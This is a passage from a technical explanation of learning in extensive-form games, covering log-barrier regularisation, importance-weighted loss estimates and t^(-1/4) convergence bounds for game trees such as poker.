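The logarithm of a product is a sum, so this penalises a small probability early in the tree once for the action itself and again for every later action that depends on it. The importance-weighted estimate divides each observed loss by the weight of the action, so in the example the player multiplies a loss after the second move by ten. The log-barrier still cancels these large factors, so the matrix-game proof also works here, with constants that also depend on the depth of the tree.

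With high probability, the gap in every round satisfies the same t^(-1/4) bound as in matrix games, except that K is now the total number of actions at all information sets of both players. The exponent is the best possible for such a guarantee, because a matrix game is a tree in which each player moves once. The bound is proportional to Kτ₀, and τ₀ may also have to grow with the tree, as it grows with K in Zhang's constants for matrix games. Fiegel and colleagues did not compute the constants for trees.

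In the ten-move example, K is about 1.4 million if both players have the same number of information sets. Each player also has to update its whole tree after every round, although it visits only ten of its information sets in that round. Fiegel and colleagues leave open whether players could update only the path they took.

The t^(-1/4) result by Maiti and colleagues for convex sets does not cover these games, even though sequence-form strategies form a convex set. The result requires each player to see their expected loss, but after a hand of poker a player sees only the outcome of that hand.
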